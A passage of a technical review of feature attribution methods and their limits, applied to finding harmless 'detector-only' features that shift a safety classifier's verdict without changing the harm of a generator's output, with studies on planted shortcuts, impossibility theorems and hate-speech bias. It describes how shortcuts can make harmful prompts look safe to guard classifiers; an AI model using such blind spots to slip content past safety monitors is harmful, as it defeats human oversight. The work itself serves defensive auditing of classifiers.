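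They used short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, 9% of which are toxic. They made each synthetic example by inserting the shortcut's tokens at random positions in a real text and setting the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every special token as a signal.

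They verified that the models relied on the shortcut by using a test set in which every example contained it. The model trained on the mixed data had to score close to 100%, and a model of the same architecture trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance. If both hold, only the shortcut can explain the first model's accuracy. The models trained on mixed data averaged over 99.9%, and those trained only on the original data got 50%. On the original test sets, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed them.

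The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens:

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens. It can separate methods with similar precision. On one toxicity task, two versions of the gradient method had precisions of 0.56 and 0.60, but the version with the higher precision needed 21 tokens to find both planted tokens, while the other needed only 13. The higher-precision version often ranked one planted token at the top and the other far down.

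The table gives the precision on the toxicity data for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
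| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The method that works best on BERT works worst on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual (skip) connections make its gradients less noisy. A method that finds a simple shortcut can also miss a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time in all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on long film reviews.

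The details of each method mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient has one component for each number in a word's embedding, and the method must reduce these to one score. For BERT, taking the L2 norm (the length of the gradient vector) gave a precision of at least 0.87 on every task, whereas averaging the components, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, never gave more than 0.46. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline raised precision on one task from 0.28 to 0.99, but using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME improved when it used 1,000 altered texts instead of 100.

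These choices may also explain why feature attribution alone found single-token shortcuts in film reviews only 12–13% of the time in an earlier paper, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). Bastings and colleagues blame the averaged gradients. The earlier paper proposes finding the training examples that most influenced a prediction and highlighting the important features in them. In a small user study, this combination helped practitioners most in finding a planted artefact.

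They therefore recommend the L2 gradient only for BERT and simple combinations of tokens. In other cases, a developer should form a hypothesis about the type of shortcut, plant one like it in the same kind of model, and use whichever method finds it. For safety classifiers, the L2 norm, like a map of absolute values, hides which words lowered the harm score.

The results come from a single run of each model. The shortcuts were also unusually easy to learn, because they were never wrong and appeared in about a sixth of the training examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker ones by swapping actors' names in film reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With the names in just 0.3% of the training reviews, a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name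 from the negative reviews replaced the original actor's. At 1%, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a name that matched its usual label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points. A safety classifier could therefore learn a shortcut from a few examples that a person checking the data would probably miss.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, favoured a label as soon as they reached the name. They developed an attribution method that traces the label these heads favour back to words in the input. Switching the heads off greatly weakened the shortcut and had little effect on the rest of the classification.

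### Cues that a model can ignore

A model can ignore a cue that perfectly predicts the label if the original features also predict it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier trained on images of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the class. The attributions highlighted the background, as they should if the model relied on it. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a model trained on this dataset was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. An attribution that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct too.

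Their remedy is to make the original features uninformative. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 it can only guess, so a model with an accuracy of 95% must rely almost entirely on the cue. A correct attribution then puts nearly all of its weight on the region R that the cue can change:

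share = Σ |sᵢ| over i in R / Σ |sᵢ| over all i

R includes the places where the cue would have been, because a model can also use its absence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models to distinguish similar species of birds. The planted cue was a blur, a change of brightness or hue, added noise, or a watermark. About 70 models exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these models none of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of the attribution in the region containing the cue. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

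### Tags, stripes and blur in images

In these experiments the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution would help someone who didn't. They imagined an engineer who received a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from X-rays and didn't know that it relied on a hospital's tag in the image.

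The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees, and recognise dog breeds. In each case they added a signal to one class: a text tag, stripes, or a blurred background. To measure reliance on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and calculated the share of predictions that switched to the signal's class. A model counted as relying on the signal if that share was above 0.85, and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class.

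Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over four methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) for the bone-age task. The "correct map" marks only the signal.

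| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Relying model and correct map, images with the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Relying and normal models, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Relying and normal models, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal model and correct map, images with the signal | 0.46–0.61 | – |

The first row is the known condition, in which the user suspects the signal and examines images that contain it. The methods find the tag but not the blur. The blur covers the whole background and has no distinctive shape, so even a map that highlighted it might look unremarkable. However, another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur model on a measure labelled "SISM-GT", which the paper doesn't define. If SISM-GT also measures similarity to the correct map, the two tables conflict.

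The second row is the unknown condition, in which the user has only images without the signal and has to notice that something is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. But a similarity of 0.35 is weak on their own scale, so the maps of the two models do look different. The row does not show whether a person would recognise the difference as a fault.

Their user study tests this more directly. On a scale from 1 to 5, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some learned beforehand which signals might be a problem. For the model that relied on such a signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about the signals. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model.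 The median fell to 2 only among informed participants who used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user names. Participants in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* were likewise unsure about a model with the background shortcut but did not reject it outright, although the maps showed the shortcut.

### False alarms on clean models

The last row of the table describes normal models, which did not rely on the tag. Their maps should have ignored the tag, but they were moderately similar to a map that marks only the tag. The similarity was even higher for dog breeds, where the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the model that used the tag. Someone looking at the normal model's map would have had at least as much reason to suspect a shortcut.

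A highlighted cue is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, unless the map of a comparable clean model does not highlight it. The same check applies to a safety classifier. If an odd string in a prompt gets a high attribution score, the developer should compute the score again with a classifier that does not react to the string. Often no such classifier is available, but the developer can still insert the string into other prompts and check whether the verdict changes. Adebayo and colleagues verified reliance this way, and the test requires only the suspect classifier.

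They advise practitioners to confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal by taking inputs that contain the signal and computing attributions for the class the signal favours. For a cue that makes harmful prompts look safe, that class is "safe".

### A trained reader instead of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar set-up in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier that takes one explanation at a time and predicts whether the explained model relies on a planted signal. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score, and 0.5 means it found no usable information.

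For each signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the reader on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients, the reader's accuracy was 72% to 83% on dSprites and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes. On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class the signal favoured. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in these explanations.

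They also question the similarity scores of Adebayo and colleagues, using ideal maps, which highlighted a stripe exactly when the model relied on it, and maps of pure noise. For images without the signal, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise maps 0.996. Their divergence scores differed clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. A high similarity score can therefore hide a small but informative difference.

The two papers disagree because their designs differed. Adebayo and colleagues measured what a map looks like and what people do with it, while Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information it contains. Cardozo and colleagues also used geometric shapes, which vary far less than the X-rays and dog photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used. Most importantly, Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to read the explanations, using thousands of examples labelled "relies" or "does not rely",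 all involving the signal on which it was tested. The signal was unknown only in that the classifier was not given its location. To build such a reader for a safety classifier, a developer would need many other classifiers with the same shortcut, and would therefore need to know the shortcut already.

The trained reader may also have detected something other than the shortcut. The two groups of models learned from different data, and any consistent difference between their maps would help it tell them apart. The results show that a faulty model's maps can differ from a clean model's even where the fault is invisible, but not that the maps identify the fault. A developer could use such differences to compare two versions of a classifier.

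Another way to find unknown shortcuts is to cluster the attribution maps of many inputs and look for groups that suggest an odd strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the best-known tool for this, SpRAy, on image classifiers. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few examples broke the link between the shortcut and the label.

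### Proposing cues and then editing them out

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system for text classifiers that looks for unknown shortcuts without using attribution. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples with the labels removed and proposes surface patterns that recur in them, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and then runs three tests on the patterns.

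The first checks whether a pattern predicts a label in the data. It uses Fisher's exact test with a correction for the large number of patterns, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on held-out examples. The ten best patterns move on to the next step.

The second test screens for reliance on the pattern. It takes examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label the pattern predicts, and checks whether the model still chooses that label more often than when the pattern is absent. For instance, if negation is associated with contradiction, the test checks whether the model labels negated sentences as contradictions when they aren't.

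In the third test, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. Rejected edits go back with feedback. For each accepted pair, the system computes

Δp = p(y given the edited text) − p(y given the original text)

where y is the label that the pattern predicts. The model counts as relying on the pattern if Δp averages below −0.03 and the difference is statistically significant.

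Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, after training both on MNLI. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The final ten all passed the reliance screen on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The patterns included two well-known shortcuts, word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. Three patterns that BERT used had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. A correlation between a pattern and a model's mistakes therefore doesn't show that the pattern causes them.

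The pattern that failed on both models was the strongest predictor in the data, with an odds ratio of 10. It pairs words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to show that a strong correlation in the data does not mean that a model exploits it. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that passed on BERT. It failed because only 27 pairs were available, which gave the test a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

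For film reviews, the system could test 13 patterns, all based on words such as "terrible" or "excellent", and the edits confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment itself. An edit that keeps a review negative has to replace "terrible" with something equally negative, so the prediction should not change.

The results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, are harder to interpret. The edits confirmed all ten patterns, most of which involved the names of social groups, on both models. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 percentage points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so the test showed that the models rely on these words without showing that they are wrong to do so. Retraining BERT's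 final layer on data balanced across nine of the patterns raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments from 59% to 72%, similar to an earlier result with hand-labelled groups.

When several patterns occurred in the same text, UNMASK usually removed them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them. When it removed them one at a time, the evidence for interjections on BERT was no longer significant. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it misses features such as topic and writing style.

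### Confirming a suspicion and finding something unexpected

A developer who already suspects that a feature is detector-only hardly needs attribution. Zhou and colleagues note that the effect of a known artefact can be measured by comparing inputs with and without it. This is leave-one-out for a single feature, applied to both d and h. The feature is detector-only if removing it clearly changes d but hardly changes h across many prompts. UNMASK checks that an edited text keeps its label, but the developer must also measure h, because the generator's response to a prompt can change even when the prompt's label does not. Wording that looks irrelevant to the request may be a compliance feature, so the developer needs a judge's scores for the answers to both versions of the prompt.

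Attribution would be most useful for discovering features that nobody has thought to test, but the evidence for this use is also the weakest. The suspicious feature has to appear in the prompts that the developer examines, the attribution has to rank it highly, and the developer has to recognise that it doesn't belong there. Planted shortcuts mostly test the ranking, under favourable conditions. Precision at k, for example, assumes that one knows how many tokens to look for. A strange token is also easier to recognise than a tone or a sentence structure, whose effect an attribution method would spread over many ordinary words. Any shortcuts in deployed guard models are unplanted, so these favourable conditions may not hold for them.

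Attribution can still suggest candidates. It takes little compute and, unlike UNMASK's language model, starts from what the classifier computes rather than from patterns in the data. The comparisons of d and h can then eliminate the false alarms. One complete run of UNMASK's funnel on MNLI cost less than $10, most of it for the edits, which gives a rough idea of how many candidates such tests can handle.

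A planted shortcut could also directly test the comparison between generator and classifier, although none of these experiments included a generator. Researchers would add a meaningless token to safe examples in a safety classifier's training data and leave the generator unchanged. After checking that the token lowers d without changing h, they would compute both attributions on harmful prompts that contain it. A good method would give the token a large negative score for d and a near-zero score for h. Repeating the test on a second classifier, trained without the token, would show how often the method gives false alarms.

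## Proofs that some questions about features cannot be settled by attribution alone

Experiments with planted shortcuts show that an attribution method can fail on a particular model, while two theorems set limits for whole families of methods. Each theorem is about a precisely defined question, but not quite the developer's question of whether a feature is detector-only.

### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

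The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A complete attribution method gives scores that add up to the change in output from the baseline. Since x is the only feature, any complete method with a baseline of 0 must give it a score of 1 for both models at x = 1. But at that point the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. If f and g were safety classifiers and x were the strength of a feature in a prompt, strengthening the feature would push f towards flagging the prompt and g away from it, even though the feature had the same attribution score for both.

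Attribution can also give different scores to models that behave identically near an input. The function max(x, 0.8) equals f everywhere above x = 0.8, so the two models behave identically around x = 1. A complete method gives x a score of 1 for f and only 0.2 for max(x, 0.8), because the two functions differ at the baseline.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist for every method that is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, when a function is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

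The theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The hypotheses might be "rises" and "falls", or "stays the same" and "changes". The user may apply any decision rule that looks only at the attribution scores. Its specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Then

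specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The result requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value and the baseline to put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with the common ReLU activation meet this last condition.

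The proof builds a model that depends only on feature j and behaves as desired near the input. By linearity and completeness, the score of j must equal the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. That average depends partly on inputs outside the neighbourhood, where the model's behaviour is not yet fixed, so we can adjust the model there to give the score any chosen value. Using the same target score for a model that rises near the input and one that falls there gives two models that no rule can distinguish using their scores.

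The theorem shows that we cannot infer a model's behaviour from an attribution score. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the requirements involved.

### How often the inference fails

Attribution might still work better on ordinary models than a worst-case theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues studied the simple family axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 and the slope have different signs between a quarter and half of the time.

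They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell on average and how much it varied. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on images.

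These tests used small changes to numbers, whereas a developer who works with text usually wants to know what happens when a word or passage is removed. The theorem does not directly cover a feature with only two values, present and absent. But a similar gap between score and behaviour appears there whenever features interact. Suppose that the harm of the output is

h = a + ½c − ac

Suppose harm is 0 with neither feature a nor feature c, 1 with a alone, ½ with c alone, and ½ with both. For example, c could be a milder request that the generator answers instead of the worse request a. Removing c from the full prompt raises harm from ½ to 1, but c's Shapley value is 0, because adding c raises harm by ½ if a is absent and lowers it by ½ if a is already present. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give c a value of 0.

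Let the classifier's score be d = 0.9a − 0.5c. The feature c made the output less harmful, so it was correct for c to lower the classifier's score. But c's attribution is 0 for harm and −0.5 for the classifier's score, which is the pattern expected of a detector-only feature.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem does not cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always tell a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the neighbourhood is small enough. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even in such a neighbourhood because they still depend on the baseline. The gradient's advantage is limited for text, because a very small neighbourhood of a word's embedding usually contains no other word, so the gradient describes changes that nobody can make to a prompt.

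*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also drops completeness but keeps a form of linearity. It defines explanations for simple functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds these explanations up to explain any continuous model. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that give up completeness, but someone still has to show that their scores can be used to answer the user's question.

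Restricting the class of models can also help. For a linear model, all the usual methods recover the correct behaviour. Limiting how fast the output can change is not enough, because the proof still works with functions that obey such a limit.

The most general way out is to make the question precise and query the model directly. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the change in a feature, and that the user wants to detect any change of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that evaluates the model at n random points. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

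1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000.

Direct querying tests a suspected detector-only feature by comparing d and h with and without it. This takes two evaluations of d but many more of h, because the generator's responses vary. If a judge labels each response harmful or harmless, 200 responses to each version are enough to estimate the difference in harm to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A smaller effect could go unnoticed, so the test can only show that the feature leaves harm unchanged to within some margin.

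### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Bilodeau and colleagues hold the model fixed. Developers also retrain their classifiers, and a feature that mattered in one version may not matter in the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what this does to rankings of collinear features, which are features so strongly correlated that one can largely stand in for another. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values across the data, and define three properties:

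- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- A ranking is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the model class contains two models that order some pair of features in opposite ways. They say a class has the Rashomon property if it contains two such models for every pair of collinear features. A complete ranking must choose an order for the pair, say j above k, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But k is more important than j in one of the two models, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

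Collinearity matters here only because it gives a reason to expect the Rashomon property. If features j and k are interchangeable in the data, swapping the two inputs of a trained model gives an equally accurate model with their importances swapped. A training procedure that treats the two features alike will then produce each order half of the time. Correlation alone is not enough. In the paper's test on Lending Club loans, three groups of features were correlated, but no pair changed order across retrained models, because the features in each pair differed clearly in importance.

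It is unclear how different the features must be. At a correlation of 0.9, with true effects that differ by 0.2, 48% of comparisons changed order according to one table in the paper, and none did according to another.

Unstable rankings are nevertheless common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models (sequences of small decision trees) on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped ranks in more than 10% of the models. *Signal or noise?* reports similar instability in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds were all accurate, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52.

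The proposed remedy is to average the importances over many retrained models and report a tie where the average shows no clear difference, but this gives up completeness. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced the reversal rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

#### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms. The main theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes the Rashomon property. The checked proof therefore shows that the conclusion follows from that property, but whether a particular family of safety classifiers has the property must be tested empirically.

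The numerical results for gradient-boosted models rely on the axioms, several of which describe an idealised training process. Under one axiom, a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. Others fix how correlated features share the splits. Together they imply that the dominant feature of a collinear group has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio is 5.26 at ρ = 0.9, but the measured ratios of split counts were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the axioms do not describe real trees closely, although the deduction from them is correct.

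#### Consequences for detector-only features

A deployed classifier has fixed weights, so its attributions are reproducible, and the theorem does not prevent a developer from finding its detector-only features. But the resulting list may be wrong for another version of the classifier. Suppose that two harmless phrases nearly always occur together in the safe training examples. One version may rely on the first phrase and the next version on the second, with the same accuracy. Each phrase is then detector-only for one version and has no effect on the other. Averaging attributions over versions would show that both phrases are risky, but not which one affects the classifier in use.

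There is some evidence of this for words. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on film reviews and compared how much attention adjacent tokens received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this result preliminary because attention weights are not the importances that their theorem describes, and because, with five models, a pair counts as unstable if just one model orders it differently.

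Correlated features also make it harder for a developer to decide what to do about a detector-only feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which are statistically unrelated to the label but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give them non-zero scores. Suppose that a count of alarming words equals a text's danger plus its amount of medical vocabulary, and that medical vocabulary is unrelated to danger. A classifier that subtracts the medical words from the count measures the danger exactly. Removing medical words that aren't counted as alarming would raise the classifier's score without changing the harm, so those words are detector-only. But a classifier that ignored medical vocabulary would make more mistakes.

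### Two causes that can replace each other

Redundancy causes trouble even when there is only one model and nobody retrains it. Suppose that a prompt makes the same dangerous request twice, in different words, and that either version is enough:

h = max(a, a′)

At (1,1), leave-one-out gives both features 0, although together they account for all of the harm. Shapley values give each ½. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline have no definite answer, because the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along the crease of the function, where the slopes are undefined. The result therefore depends on the software's convention.

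The two sets of scores answer different questions. Leave-one-out shows whether a feature is necessary given everything else in the prompt, and Shapley values show how much it contributes on average as the prompt is assembled. The difference matters when the classifier recognises only one of the two wordings. Add an unrelated feature c that has no effect on harm, and let

d = 0.8a − 0.2a′ − 0.2c

With all three present, d is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. The scores for a, a′ and c are:

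| Method | Harm h | Classifier score d |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½, 0 | 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 |

Leave-one-out cannot distinguish a′ from c, because both lower the classifier's score and removing either leaves the harm unchanged. But a′ restates the dangerous request, and it would cause all the harm in a prompt without a. Shapley values distinguish a′ from c here, but they failed in the earlier example, where opposite effects cancelled.

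A stricter test avoids both errors by requiring that adding c never changes the harm, whichever other features are present. A feature that passes has a Shapley value of 0, but a feature can have a Shapley value of 0 and still fail. For a prompt with five passages, the test compares 16 pairs of prompts, which takes 6,400 responses at 200 per prompt. This is feasible for a few suspicious prompts, but testing every word in them is not.

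### Crediting only what the rest of the prompt does not supply

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method for prompts with repeated content. They call it RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It divides the prompt into units such as instructions, retrieved documents and turns of dialogue, and scores unit Cᵢ by its conditional mutual information with the output T:

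Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T given all the other units)

This is the average amount by which learning Cᵢ reduces the uncertainty about T for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. Dividing each Δᵢ by their sum makes the scores add up to 1. To apply the method to harm, one would use a judge's score as T.

Two exact copies of a passage both score 0, as they do with leave-one-out, because each can be fully predicted from the other. Sengupta and colleagues state this as a corollary, but it conflicts with other parts of their paper. In their opening example, one person gives directions to a café and a second repeats them. They say that a good explanation credits the first person and gives the second almost nothing, but their formula gives both people the same score. They also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but adding a copy reduces the original's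 score to 0.

When the two causes are not exact copies, the answer depends on how often they occur together. Mutual information is an average over many prompts, so a single fixed prompt does not determine it. Suppose again that h = max(a, a′), with each feature present in half of the prompts. If the features occur independently, each has a Δ of 0.5 bits. If they agree in 90% of prompts, Δ falls to 0.23 bits. After normalisation, each still gets half of the credit until they always agree, when both drop to 0. If the output had another cause that nothing else duplicated, that cause would get a growing share of the credit as the two features agreed more often, until it had all of it.

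RISE can also miss a detector-only feature. If c occurs in exactly the prompts that contain a, knowing whether a is present is enough to know whether c is. c then scores 0 for the classifier as well as for harm, even if removing it would change the verdict. A developer can prevent this by creating altered prompts in which each feature is switched on and off independently. In the example with a, a′ and c, RISE then gives scores of ½, ½ and 0 for harm, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the classifier's verdict, which correctly marks c as detector-only. However, the scores do not show that c pushes the verdict towards "safe", because mutual information is never negative.

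A developer can also score redundant units as a group. Two exact copies that each score 0 separately receive full credit together, because nothing else in the prompt supplies what they contain. But the developer has to know which units to group, and paraphrases are harder to match than copies.

The experiments provide little evidence that RISE improves on simpler methods. Sengupta and colleagues tested it on question-answering prompts with GPT-2, an early, small language model. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical averages on both measures. Another test, on 20 prompts with duplicates and paraphrases, mainly measured how far credit fragments across repeated units. RISE scored 0.50, which was better than a perturbation method (0.73) but worse than attention weights (0.29). RISE's rankings were also the least stable of the three, with a rank correlation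 of 0.31 between versions of a prompt, compared with 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for perturbation. Sengupta and colleagues regard this instability as intended, because RISE moves credit away from repeated content.

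## Identity terms in hate speech classifiers

Hate speech classifiers provide the earliest well-studied case of a harmless feature that changes a harm classifier's scores, and nobody planted the feature. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that a classifier for toxic comments gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so it helped predict the toxic label. Dixon and colleagues use the term identity-term bias for cases where a classifier performs better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others.

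Adding 4,620 Wikipedia passages with harmless uses of the affected terms to the training data reduced the bias. The differences in false positive rates between terms shrank by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding random Wikipedia passages did not help.

The harm in this case is in the text itself and there is no generator, so h(x) is whether x is hateful, which a person can judge by reading it. The same identity term can mislead the classifier in one text and be part of the harm in another. The identity term in "I am a gay man" is a detector-only feature, but the one in "I hate women" is part of the harm because hate speech needs a group as its target, which is why "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech.

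### Penalising the attribution

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used attribution to find and reduce this bias. They trained a linear model and BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They then picked 25 group identifiers, such as "muslim", "black" and "women", from the words with the largest weights in the linear model.

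BERT has no such weights to read, so they used an attribution method called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). Leave-one-out measures what a word contributes in one particular sentence. SOC has a language model rewrite the words around a phrase p many times, masks p in each version, and averages the changes:

φ(p) = average of [s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". The 20 words with the highest average scores on the test posts included "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim", as well as slurs.

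To check whether this affected predictions, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the identifiers. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT flagged 22% of the articles as hate speech.

The simplest remedy is to delete the identifiers from all texts before training and testing. The alternative, explanation regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss L′:

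L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the listed identifiers w in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. These words stay in the classifier's input, but training pushes their average contribution towards zero. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. Recall is the share of hateful Gab posts that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines recall with the share of flagged posts that were hateful.

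| Classifier | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| BERT, identifiers deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| BERT, SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| BERT, SOC penalty, α = 1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

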